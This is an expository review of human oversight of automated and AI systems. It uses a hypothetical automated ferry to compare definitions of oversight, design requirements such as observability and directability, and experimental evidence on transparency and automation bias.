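Human oversight can take at least three forms. Gaube and colleagues illustrate them with software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. The software's transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, and even less accurate when the applicant's first language is not English.

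- *Real-time oversight* deals with individual outputs before they do harm. A hiring manager sees a warning about one applicant's transcript, ignores the score and judges the interview herself.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people use it. A technician tracks whether scores drift for particular groups, and can switch the scoring off.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer decides whether a reported pattern amounts to unfair treatment, and can also stop the system.

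The hiring manager cannot detect discrimination across thousands of applicants from the few she sees, and the technician's statistics arrive too late to help someone who lost an interview last week. Different forms of oversight therefore need different information. Writing down who does what also revealed a weakness in this example, because each of the two formally designated overseers might leave a problem to the other.

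### Three standards of success

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this.

Under *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, an automated ferry alerts its operator that fog has obscured its cameras, and she steers it to the quay. Under *error detection*, the operator has to recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. She may receive no alert and have to notice for herself that the ferry has failed to detect a kayak.

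*Synergy* also requires the operator to leave the system alone when it is right, often enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. In a hypothetical example, the software by itself would cause ten accidents in 10,000 crossings. An operator who prevents eight of them is good at detecting errors. But if she also takes over a hundred times unnecessarily and causes nine accidents by doing so, the total is eleven, so passengers would be safer without her.

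Each of these standards requires more judgement from the overseer than the one before, but acting isn't necessarily harder. For example, steering a ferry through fog at a moment's notice may take more skill than correcting a mistake in good weather.

Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by what the overseer is able and willing to do, rather than by the harm prevented. The two approaches can give different results if the ferry goes a year without needing help. Its operator may meet all four conditions without preventing any harm, and an operator who sleeps through every shift may still have a perfect record. Accidents on a reliable ferry are too rare to tell these operators apart, so a company would have to test them with drills or simulated faults.

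### Oversight or control?

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would describe much of the operator's work as control. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits, human approval and shutdown procedures. They use "oversight" for policy, governance and review after the event, such as reading logs, investigating accidents and imposing liability. Their term for both together is "supervision".

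The distinction between control and oversight draws on research about company boards, in which control means being able to start, limit or stop an activity, while oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. The distinction helps avoid mistaking oversight for control. For example, a ferry company that studies every near miss may learn a great deal, but if nobody can stop the ferry during a crossing, the company cannot step in to prevent a collision.

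Manheim and Homewood allow some overlap between oversight and control. They also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and intervenes or fixes failures. They say oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. On this reading, the operator oversees the ferry while she watches it and controls it when she slows it down. This describes her job well but undermines the rule about timing, because watching a crossing is neither a review after the event nor governance.

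Whether an inspector's work counts as oversight also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example, an automated production line makes goods and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. If the system is only the production line, the inspector is outside it and oversees what it has produced. If the system includes the inspector, she is part of how it controls its output. They say that managers must choose where to draw the boundary, and that the choice can affect how they run the plant. For instance, managers who count the inspector as part of the system would have to include her mistakes in its error rate.

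### In the loop and on the loop

A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. Usage varies, partly because "in the loop" has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model.

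Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image of a loop with a test of whether the system would still produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, she is in the loop and her role is constitutive. If it would, but she can prevent or change the output, she is on the loop and her role is corrective. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

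Suppose the ferry is ready to leave. One version of the software displays "Depart?" and waits for the operator to press yes. Another displays "Departing in ten seconds" with a cancel button. The screens look similar, but if the operator is away, the ferry stays at the quay under the first version and leaves under the second. Baum and Laux point out that the scale of automation levels used by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if one were only slightly more automated than the other.

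People on the loop can act at different times. In *synchronous* involvement, they can intervene before an output takes effect. In *asynchronous* involvement, they review the system's past behaviour and change what it does in future. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classes periodic review as asynchronous. In *anticipatory* involvement, they set limits before the system acts and can revise them later. For example, a car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity still has a corrective role.

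Baum and Laux then argue that oversight always means being on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene in order to reduce risks substantially. Someone who has to approve every decision is part of the process she would be checking. She may click "approve" without looking, and the company can still truthfully say that a human made every decision. One person can both approve decisions and oversee the system, but Baum and Laux consider this a design problem because people are poor judges of a process they help run. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, or showing the person where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

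Approval seems to count as oversight in some cases. An operator who checks the canal before each departure and sometimes refuses to let the ferry leave is reducing risk in the way Sterz and colleagues describe. Baum and Laux can classify her checking as a second role, but she performs both roles by pressing the same button. They are still right to warn about rubber-stamping, because an operator who approves every departure regardless of conditions does not reduce risk.

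Baum and Laux also ask how the overseer forms her judgement. An operator who watches the canal through an ordinary camera can reach her own view of the danger, an arrangement they call complementary. If she sees only the software's map of detected boats, her judgement depends on the software, and they call the arrangement hybrid. They note that relying on the system's own representations erodes the independence that oversight requires.

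### One ferry under four definitions

A hypothetical ferry company divides its safety work among four people. The operator must approve each departure, then watches the crossing and can take over. A trainee watches the same pictures without any controls and writes a report afterwards. On Fridays, an engineer reads the week's logs and may increase the distance the ferry keeps from kayaks. Before each season, a manager sets the wind speed above which the software keeps the ferry in port. None of the four papers discusses this case, but their definitions imply the following conclusions.

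| Activity | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each departure | Oversight, and effective if she meets the four conditions | Real-time oversight, if her task is to check for risks | Control | In the loop; not oversight in itself |
| Operator watches and can take over | Oversight, and effective if she meets the four conditions | Real-time oversight | Active oversight while she watches, control when she acts | On the loop; oversight if she is properly prepared |
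| Trainee watches without controls | A mere observer, so not effective | Oversight only if her job includes flagging problems | Passive oversight, through her report | Not on the loop during the crossing |
| Engineer reviews logs and changes a setting | Adjusting a setting counts, other engineering work may not | Systemic oversight | Oversight, leading to a new control | On the loop, asynchronously |
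| Manager sets a wind limit | Could count as adjusting a setting | Mainly preparation for oversight | Control | On the loop in advance, if the manager can revise the limit |

The accounts disagree most about the manager's wind limit. Manheim and Homewood would call it control because it restricts the ferry before anything goes wrong. Baum and Laux would call it a human role on the loop. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues behind the 2026 framework, says that training, design and organisational conditions make oversight possible but are not oversight themselves. However, Gaube and colleagues mention that highly autonomous systems may also need guardrails set in advance.

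### Which disagreements matter

Some of these differences are only about words. Different authors call the engineer's Friday review systemic oversight, oversight after the event, or asynchronous involvement on the loop, but in each case she needs the same logs and authority to change the setting. Likewise, the operator needs the same screen and controls whether her takeover is called oversight or control.

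The definition of "human oversight" starts to matter when a rule or contract uses the term, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does in requiring it for high-risk systems. A ferry company using the term in Manheim and Homewood's main sense might offer a weekly review of logs, while passengers assumed that someone could stop the ferry. A contract can avoid this misunderstanding by stating what the overseer must be able to do and how quickly.

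The choice between a gate and a switch determines what the software does when the operator does nothing. A ferry can usually wait safely at the quay for approval. If it stops in mid-canal until someone presses a button, it may drift into other boats, so it needs to be able to continue or hold its position by itself. A company could reasonably use a gate for departures and a switch for the crossing.

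Whether approval counts as oversight affects staffing. A company that accepts Baum and Laux's argument cannot treat the operator's approvals as its safeguard. It must prepare her to watch and intervene, and perhaps pay someone else to check how often she approves without looking. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions also affect the work schedule, because one of them is self-control, and a company that takes it seriously has to limit long, dull shifts.

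The choice of standard affects both the equipment and how the company tests it. For handover, the ferry's software must detect situations it can't handle and alert the operator in time. For error detection, the operator needs a view of the canal that does not depend on what the software has detected, and the company can use a simulator to test whether she notices a kayak hidden from the software. For synergy, the company must record needless takeovers as well as missed errors, because counting only the errors operators caught would reward them for taking over too often.

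## Which design requirements do they share?

Transparency and human oversight share many design requirements. On an automated ferry, for example, both require screens that show what the ferry is doing and what it will do next, and alarms that an operator notices and understands. Oversight also requires a way for the operator to act on what she sees.

In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, presented at the European Safety and Reliability Conference, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed how research on safety-critical automation uses the word "oversight". They reused a database of papers on automation design in safety-critical industries from Saghafian and colleagues' transparency review. The database came from a November 2022 search covering the previous ten years. Fifteen papers contained "oversight" or "human oversight". The team could not get the full text of two and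 judged one irrelevant, which left twelve to analyse.

Saghafian and colleagues found that the papers on oversight describe it much as others describe transparency, with the same concern for situation awareness, workload and trust. But oversight in these papers also involves intervening. One paper on automated ships has "autonomy operators" who monitor the vessel and the traffic around it and provide backup interventions, and another recommends that people be able to override a machine's decisions. Saghafian and colleagues conclude that oversight is "a step beyond transparency". In their view, transparency lets the operator understand the system, while oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene, reverse faulty decisions and adjust the system's settings.

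The conclusion is reasonable, but it is more an argument than a result of the review, which cites none of the twelve papers to support it. Three of the twelve do not appear in the results at all. The review states that it is not a systematic review of the term, and it would have missed a paper about taking over from automation that never used the word "oversight". The search also predates all four definitions compared in the previous section, so the review mostly captures how engineers and psychologists used the word before lawyers and philosophers took an interest in it.

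### Eight recommendations for designers

Saghafian and colleagues also drew eight design implications from the papers. The table sorts them by whether they mainly help the operator understand the situation, act, or do both. The sorting and the ferry examples are not from the review.

| Recommendation | Mainly serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the automation's workings observable, and fit the display to the division of tasks | Understanding | The operator sees what the ferry is doing and which tasks are hers. |
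| Use touch to direct attention | Understanding | A vibrating seat makes her look up but does not slow the ferry. |
| Standardise alerts and threat estimates across manufacturers | Understanding | The same tone means the same danger on every ferry she watches. |
| Avoid excessive caution, such as false alarms in emergency braking | Understanding | She goes on taking the alarms seriously. |
| Let person and machine share the initiative, and adapt to conditions | Action | She can delegate a task, and critical actions stay under her control. |
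| Choose a suitable level of automation for each task, and check its effects on people | Both | A task she still does herself keeps her informed and in practice. |
| Give the job to trained, experienced operators | Both | Experience helps her judge a situation and hold back from needless interventions. |
| Design for the special conditions of remote work | Both | She needs feedback to replace what she would feel on board, and rules that let her act on it. |

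Some of these recommendations could go in another category. Making emergency braking less jumpy changes what the vehicle does, but the recommendation is meant to keep the driver vigilant. Sharing the initiative also reduces the operator's mental load, which leaves her more attention for monitoring.

Four of the eight recommendations serve only understanding, and just one mainly serves action. None specifies a stop control, a procedure for taking over or a safe state, although the review treats the transfer of control and the return to safety as what distinguishes oversight. The overlap between oversight and transparency therefore partly reflects what researchers have recommended so far. These recommendations also have a narrow base, since all eight come from six papers.

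A newer study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), drew on four workshops, each with three experts in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. In the discussions that followed, the groups identified four things overseers need: a clear understanding of their role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and exchange with colleagues and the AI.

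Only the need for insight is a need for transparency. None of the eight recommendations addresses the wish to contribute something meaningful, though it affects whether an overseer stays motivated. Twelve people grading tests don't represent ferry operators well, but a shore operator with nothing to do for most of her shift might well share that wish.

### Observability, predictability and directability

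Engineers who design robots to work with people have a shorter list of requirements. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that many systems perform adequately only because their operators are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative machines. They wanted designers to build in two characteristics from the beginning. *Observability* lets users see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and *directability* lets them redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to intervene.

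*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) separated predictability from observability and based a design method on these two properties and directability. By its definitions, an automated ferry is observable if the operator can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it has registered about the task and the surroundings. It is predictable if she can reasonably rely on its actions when planning her own, and directable if she can influence its behaviour.

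A system can be predictable without a screen. If a ferry always slows down before it turns, anyone who has watched it for a week, including kayakers, can tell when it is about to turn. Johnson and colleagues mention prior agreements and training as other sources of predictability. Simple, regular behaviour may help more than a detailed forecast on the display.

Their example of a guide dog shows why directability is necessary. Once a blind person depends on the dog to find a safe path, the person needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a captain needs to direct the navigation software only when the company hands the steering to it.

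Directability comes in degrees. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) describes a range from infrequent or gross control to continuous and fine control. A ferry with only a stop button is at the low end, and one that the operator can steer by joystick is at the high end. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for sufficient, not maximum, observability, predictability and directability, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They suggest finding out what is sufficient by listing every subtask, who can perform it, how reliably, and who could help. If the software sometimes misses kayaks and a person could spot them, the two should work together on that subtask, and the designer can then ask what the person would need to see and do.

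Under this method, the machine may also direct the person. Johnson and colleagues count a suggestion or a warning as directing someone if it is likely to change what that person does. For example, the ferry directs its operator when its alarm makes her look at the canal.

### Does directability belong to transparency?

Saghafian and colleagues write in their abstract that observability, predictability and directability are crucial to achieving transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an earlier review that grouped them in the same way, counting the model from *Coactive Design* as one of four models of transparency.

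One argument for this grouping is that the same piece of equipment often provides all three. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes a two-legged robot that plans a path and then its footsteps. After each plan, the robot stops so that an operator can preview the plan, approve or reject it, and adjust the planner's settings. The preview makes the robot predictable, and the buttons and settings make it directable. A ferry could have a similar screen that shows its intended path on a chart, with a handle for dragging the path further from a kayak. There would be little benefit in having separate teams design the path display and the handle.

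But if a fault disconnects the handle while the line stays visible, the handle becomes what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The ferry is still observable and predictable, but no longer directable. The reverse can happen if the screen goes dark while the joystick still works.

Directability can also be a separate engineering problem that a better display would not solve. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a team that wanted operators to be able to change the priorities of a spacecraft's control software during a mission. The software had learned its behaviour by trial and error, and the technique for adjusting it in real time was not mature enough to use. Operators could instead choose among several ready-trained versions, such as one that saved fuel and one that was more aggressive, but after that they had few ways to direct particular actions.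 The safety algorithms that ran alongside were much easier to direct, because operators could switch some of their parameters on or off and change their priorities.

Most of the definitions separate transparency from the ability to direct or control a system. Alonso and de la Puente equate transparency with observability and predictability, and leave out directability. In a design guide, MITRE (2018), a US non-profit research organisation, put directability requirements under their own heading, including one on the operator's privilege over system control. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that modify themselves, defines transparency as making sources, operations and changes available for inspection, and controllability as whether interventions have their intended effects.

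Directability therefore belongs to oversight. Saghafian and colleagues say transparency lacks the ability to intervene and adjust the system, so if directability were part of transparency, their "step beyond" would add little. Their abstract makes more sense as a list of what designers need on the way to oversight. Information *about* directability does belong to transparency, though. The operator needs to see which controls currently work, and a loose handle is as much a part of the ferry's state as its speed.

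### Questions an explanation should answer

DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew up a list of questions for its work on explainable AI. Alonso and de la Puente quote them as the least that an explanation interface should be able to answer. With invented answers for the ferry, they are:

- *Why did the system do that and not something else?* It slowed down instead of turning because there were moored boats on the left.
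- *When does the system succeed, and when does it fail?* It detects kayaks well in daylight and poorly when low sun shines into the cameras.
- *When can the user trust the system?* On this crossing, until about seven in the evening.
- *How can the user correct an error?* Press "hold position", then mark the missed kayak on the video.

The answer about moored boats helps the operator understand something that has already happened. The answers about sunlight help her decide how closely to watch, and she could learn most of them in training. The answer about correcting an error is true only if there is a working "hold position" button. A designer can answer the other questions by adding information, but may have to add a control to answer this one properly.

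An interface could also truthfully reply, "You can't," which would be a good explanation of a ferry that nobody can oversee. Saghafian and colleagues say the questions connect explainability to human intervention, and this question is the one that connects them.

Here, "correct" can mean stopping the ferry before it reaches the kayak or getting the software to recognise kayaks like this one in future. The operator can stop the ferry by holding position. Marking the video may improve recognition if engineers use her marks to retrain the software. An explanation that covers only retraining would not help her avoid the kayak.

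### Endsley's path from display to intervention

An operator who has a control and a good display may still fail to act. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) presents the Human-Autonomy System Oversight model, which Endsley first published in *From Here to Autonomy*. In this model, the design of the interface and the way people and automation share the work affect the operator's attention and engagement. These affect her situation awareness, which affects how well she can oversee the system and intervene.

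The ferry's display might mark a kayak and show that the ferry is not slowing. The operator has to be looking at that screen and be engaged enough to think about what she sees. She then has to realise that the two will collide, and slow the ferry. If any of these steps fails, a good display has no effect on the crossing.

Transparency enters early in this path, as a property of the interface. Endsley also advises that interfaces make the automation's modes and limits easy to see and support the operator when control returns to her unexpectedly. The division of work between operator and automation matters separately from the interface, because two operators with identical screens will not be equally engaged if only one of them chooses the route.

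The National Academies note that people's level of trust in an AI system directly affects where they direct their attention, and therefore their situation awareness. After a thousand good crossings, a ferry operator may be looking elsewhere when the display shows that this one is different. Endsley wants trust to depend on the situation, so she says an operator should be able to tell whether the system is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions it was programmed for, and whether its actions will meet the operator's goals. For example, a ferry's system may be working perfectly but getting bad data because the sun is in its cameras.

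The model combines findings from separate lines of research and does not quantify the links, so a designer cannot use it to calculate how much a better screen would improve interventions. It is more useful for finding where a failure occurred. If an operator missed a kayak that was plainly marked on her screen, adding more information to the screen is probably the wrong fix.

### An alarm that meets three preconditions

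Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring, one half of oversight, as a signal detection task in which a person gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. They give it three preconditions: the right information must be available in time, the overseer must detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. These correspond roughly to the early steps of Endsley's path. A hypothetical alarm on the ferry illustrates each one.

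The alarm is for objects that the ferry's cameras have failed to identify, so it cannot rely on the camera software alone. It goes off when the radar has tracked something for two seconds on a course that will meet the ferry's, but the camera software has found no matching object. Gaube and colleagues list discrepancies between a system's output and a valid outside benchmark among the useful cues.

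Information also has to arrive early enough for the operator to act on it. Saghafian and colleagues cite a figure of about 27 seconds for drivers to recover from another task before taking over a car. At 3 knots, the ferry covers about 42 metres in that time, so an alarm triggered 40 metres from a stationary kayak could be too late for an operator who was busy with another ferry. The designer might set the alarm for 45 seconds before the two are due to meet, which would leave her 18 seconds to act. The car figure is only a starting point, and the company would have to time its own operators in a simulator. A kayak that comes out from behind a moored boat may leave far less time, so the ferry must also be able to slow down without her. The National Academies describe a similar limit for AI systems that work too fast for people to prevent an error, though a person can still switch the automation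 off or change how it behaves afterwards.

The designer makes the alarm easy to detect by giving it a tone that the control room uses for nothing else and a vibration in the operator's seat. Her main screen switches to the camera on the ferry that triggered the alarm and draws a box around where the radar found the object. The alarm continues until she acknowledges it, because a one-second signal is easy to miss during a phone call. If waves and gulls set it off every few minutes, she will soon stop looking up, so the company has to count false alarms as well as missed objects and adjust the two-second rule accordingly.

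She could still see the box and misread it. "Obstacle warning" might suggest that the ferry has detected an obstacle and is dealing with it, when it isn't. The message should read something like "Ferry 2: object ahead, not identified. Ferry is not slowing. 45 seconds." Under a standing rule, she then treats the object as a person unless the picture shows that the water is clear. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards of this kind, along with feedback on past outcomes, so after each alarm the company tells her what the object turned out to be. They also warn that the perceived drawbacks of intervening can affect how people interpret what they see.

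In Johnson's terms, the alarm makes the ferry more observable and predictable, and it directs the operator's attention, but it gives her no new way to direct the ferry. It also will not alert her to an object that both sensors miss, such as a swimmer low in the water. To spot one, she still needs an ordinary view of the canal and a reason to keep looking at it.

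## Does transparency help people catch and correct failures?

A shore operator who can see what her ferry is doing should notice sooner when it goes wrong. Researchers test this by varying how much information people get about an automated system and comparing how well they work with it. More information often helps people understand the system and use its good advice. There is weaker evidence that it helps them catch the system's mistakes, and few experiments have tested whether people then correct those mistakes.

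### How researchers score detection

Signal detection theory sorts decisions into four kinds, according to whether there was a signal and whether the person responded. Responding to a signal is a *hit*, and failing to respond to one is a *miss*. Responding when there is no signal is a *false alarm*, and not responding when there is none is a *correct rejection*.

In an invented example, the ferry's software proposes 100 manoeuvres, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The operator accepts or rejects each one, so there are four possible outcomes. Their names depend on what the researcher treats as the signal. For oversight, the natural signal is the software's error. Studies of decision aids often use good advice as the signal instead, so a "hit" means accepting good advice and a "correct rejection" means catching an error.

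| What happens | How often | Name if the signal is an error | Name if the signal is good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong, she rejects it | 12 of 20 | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Advice is wrong, she accepts it | 8 of 20 | Miss | False alarm |
| Advice is right, she rejects it | 8 of 80 | False alarm | Miss |
| Advice is right, she accepts it | 72 of 80 | Correct rejection | Hit |

The operator decides correctly 84 times out of 100. Someone who accepted every proposal without looking would be right 80 times.

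Because overall accuracy can mislead in this way, researchers also calculate sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well a person tells good advice from bad. With good advice as the signal, the formula is *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the operator has a *d′* of 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. A score of 0 would mean she could not tell good advice from bad. Bias (*c*) measures how ready she is to accept advice of either kind. It is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, or −0.51. A negative score means she leans towards accepting.

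Suppose the company now gives her a better display. She accepts 76 of the 80 good proposals instead of 72, but still rejects only 12 of the 20 bad ones. Her correct decisions rise to 88 and her *d′* to 1.90, while her *c* falls to −0.70. She has become more accurate and more sensitive without catching any more errors. A company that says its display improves accuracy should therefore also report what share of the bad proposals people rejected.

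*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. The operator shows it if she accepts a manoeuvre without looking at the canal. A negative *c* does not prove automation bias, because it is reasonable to lean towards software that is right four times out of five. A wrong acceptance does not prove it either, since she may have looked carefully and misjudged the distance. To distinguish automation bias from these other explanations, researchers can also record whether people checked the advice and how long they took to decide.

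### What 17 studies found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Nine involved military tasks, and twelve used participants who were not experts in the work, typically students or local volunteers. They grouped the studies by what participants had to do.

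| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | One study measured it, with conflicting results | No change | Usually better judgement of proposals; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise, and step in when needed | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
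| Watch only | 6 | Better in some studies, unchanged in others | Mixed | Almost no data |

The most direct evidence on catching errors comes from the first group. In three studies, people with more transparency accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones, while a fourth found no effect. In another study, airline pilots working as ground operators checked the system's proposed diversions less often when the system was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the pilots already understood the plan, but it is worrying if they had stopped evaluating the proposals.

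The conflicting results on situation awareness came from one study that measured it in two ways. Transparency improved participants' answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect how confident people feel about their awareness.

People supervising drones had better situation awareness when the display showed each drone's past, present or projected path. Other people supervised a small robot on a track, which announced either "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left" or a longer version that added it was turning to avoid a collision. The longer version did not improve awareness, and participants rated the task as more *physically* demanding, perhaps because they had more to read.

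Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency looks promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise, but that its effect on people who only watch is unclear. They caution that the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people and that some studies reported hardly any statistics.

### What this means for claims about oversight

In the six watch-only studies, participants could not have prevented an accident. Some, for example, watched a self-driving car and had no need to intervene, whatever it did. These studies can show that a display helps people understand a machine, but not that people would stop it in time. The six studies of proposals come closer, but accepting or rejecting a proposal is more like approving an action before it starts than taking over one already under way. In the remaining five studies, people had to step into a process that was already running.

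None of the 17 studies tested the *Coactive Design* model, the one that includes directability. All compared less transparent designs with more transparent ones, so at best they measure the benefit of information to people who already have working controls. They cannot show whether an operator with a joystick prevents more accidents than one with only a stop button, or whether a better display can make up for poor controls.

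A ferry company could fairly cite this research to argue that a transparent display may help an operator judge what the software is doing. Citing it as proof of effective oversight would assume that the operator can also change what the ferry does.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

The exception among the supervisors comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator.

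The first two experiments covered automation for individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the transparent versions, screens showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and crews also received spoken and visual messages about it. These crews responded faster to upsets, noticed more process deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, where the spoken messages named the failed equipment and also explained why it failed.

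In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting up a cold reactor, and the crew had to step in if it was interrupted. Some crews had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. Others had additional screens that showed its current step, its alerts, and its past and planned actions. The screens did not improve situation awareness, workload or success in reaching goals. Crews with the screens noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked the plant's information less often.

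Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens distracted them from the plant. A ferry operator could likewise miss a kayak crossing the camera picture while reading the ferry's account of its plans beside it.

Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle from components to agents. But their results do not show that agents caused the difference, because the third experiment also relied on separate screens. The first two experiments used some dedicated displays but put much of the information beside the component it described. Another experiment could test this by displaying the agent's activity on the crew's normal screens. Until someone runs it, a ferry designer would be wise to draw the software's detections and planned path on the live video instead of adding another monitor.

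### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled the results of many experiments in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that this analysis found transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but later in the paper they call the accuracy benefit small to medium. Wickens worked on both papers, so the discrepancy is probably a slip or a difference between measures, but it makes the word "large" hard to rely on.

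Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency is ineffective, because an average over ten studies can be too uncertain to distinguish from zero even if several of them found real gains.

The disagreement probably comes from the choice of studies. Sargent and colleagues counted quite different things as transparency, including raw data, the system's confidence in its own answer, and instructions about how its algorithm works. If some of these help much more than others, the average will depend on how many studies of each are included. It will also depend on the tasks studied. Averaging the nuclear crews' gains from component displays with their losses from agent displays could hide both by producing a result close to zero.

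Even the best-known design model has not produced consistent results. Eight of the 17 studies in the 2022 review used the three-level model by Chen and her colleagues. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues examined the evidence for that model and found that performance improved from level to level as predicted in some cases but not others. They judged it premature to treat the model as validated.

A designer would learn more from the individual experiments than from either average. The experiments useful for oversight are those that include wrong advice and report how often people rejected it.

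### How much reasoning to disclose

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that a short explanation can greatly reduce complacency, but that adding one more piece of information can undo much of the gain. Sixty participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and reading messages from a commander. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions. Participants should have rejected six of these because of information in the commander's messages.

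One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestions. A second group also saw the reason for each one. The third group saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, for example one, four or six hours.

| What the group saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 |

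People who saw the reason for each suggestion caught almost five of the six errors on average, while people who saw only the suggestions caught fewer than three. The groups did not differ significantly in how many good suggestions they rejected, so seeing the reasons had made people better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious.

Wright and colleagues think that showing people the age of the information made them more complacent because it was ambiguous. A participant who learns that a report is six hours old has reason to doubt it but no way to resolve that doubt, so she may leave the decision to the agent. The researchers also suggest that the extra information was beginning to overwhelm people. But neither the participants' workload ratings nor the eye-tracking data showed that the third group was working harder, so ambiguity seems the better explanation.

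The group that caught the most errors gave RoboLeader the lowest combined score for usability and trust, although the difference between its score and the suggestion-only group's could be due to chance. A company that chose between these three displays by asking users which they liked might reject the one that worked best.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about the alternative route. Access to the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation may be most useful to people who have few other ways to check a suggestion, such as a ferry operator in fog.

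Transparency cannot help people catch errors if they aren't paying attention. Wright and colleagues recruited 76 people for the first experiment and had to exclude three who fell asleep during the session.

### Accepting good advice without catching more errors

More recent experiments have found the same pattern as in the invented example, where a better display raises accuracy but does not help people catch more errors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles each time. A software aid compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of detection, allowing for conditions such as rain, and recommended one. Its recommendation was right 75% of the time.

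For half the missions, the students saw little more than how much weight the aid gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw bar charts of the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had included. If the aid had left out the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, and if it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the chart showed the wrong number. Students had up to 25 seconds to compare the chart with the map, which showed the correct information.

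With the charts, participants accepted more of the aid's good advice, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. Their *d′* rose and they became more inclined to agree with the aid, but they did not reject more of its bad advice. The paper's title is accurate, but the improvement came from the missions in which the aid was already right.

The paper suggests that people may not examine transparent displays closely enough to check the advice. In an experiment it cites by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), participants knew in advance how reliable the aid would be. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. This fits Endsley's automation conundrum.

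In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) gave participants a similar task and a calculator for checking the aid's advice, and charged them for each use. People with the more transparent aid checked its advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the drop in checking as a benefit, which it is if people checked less because the display had already answered their question. But they may have checked less because the display looked convincing, which would be automation bias, and the number of checks alone cannot show which explanation is right.

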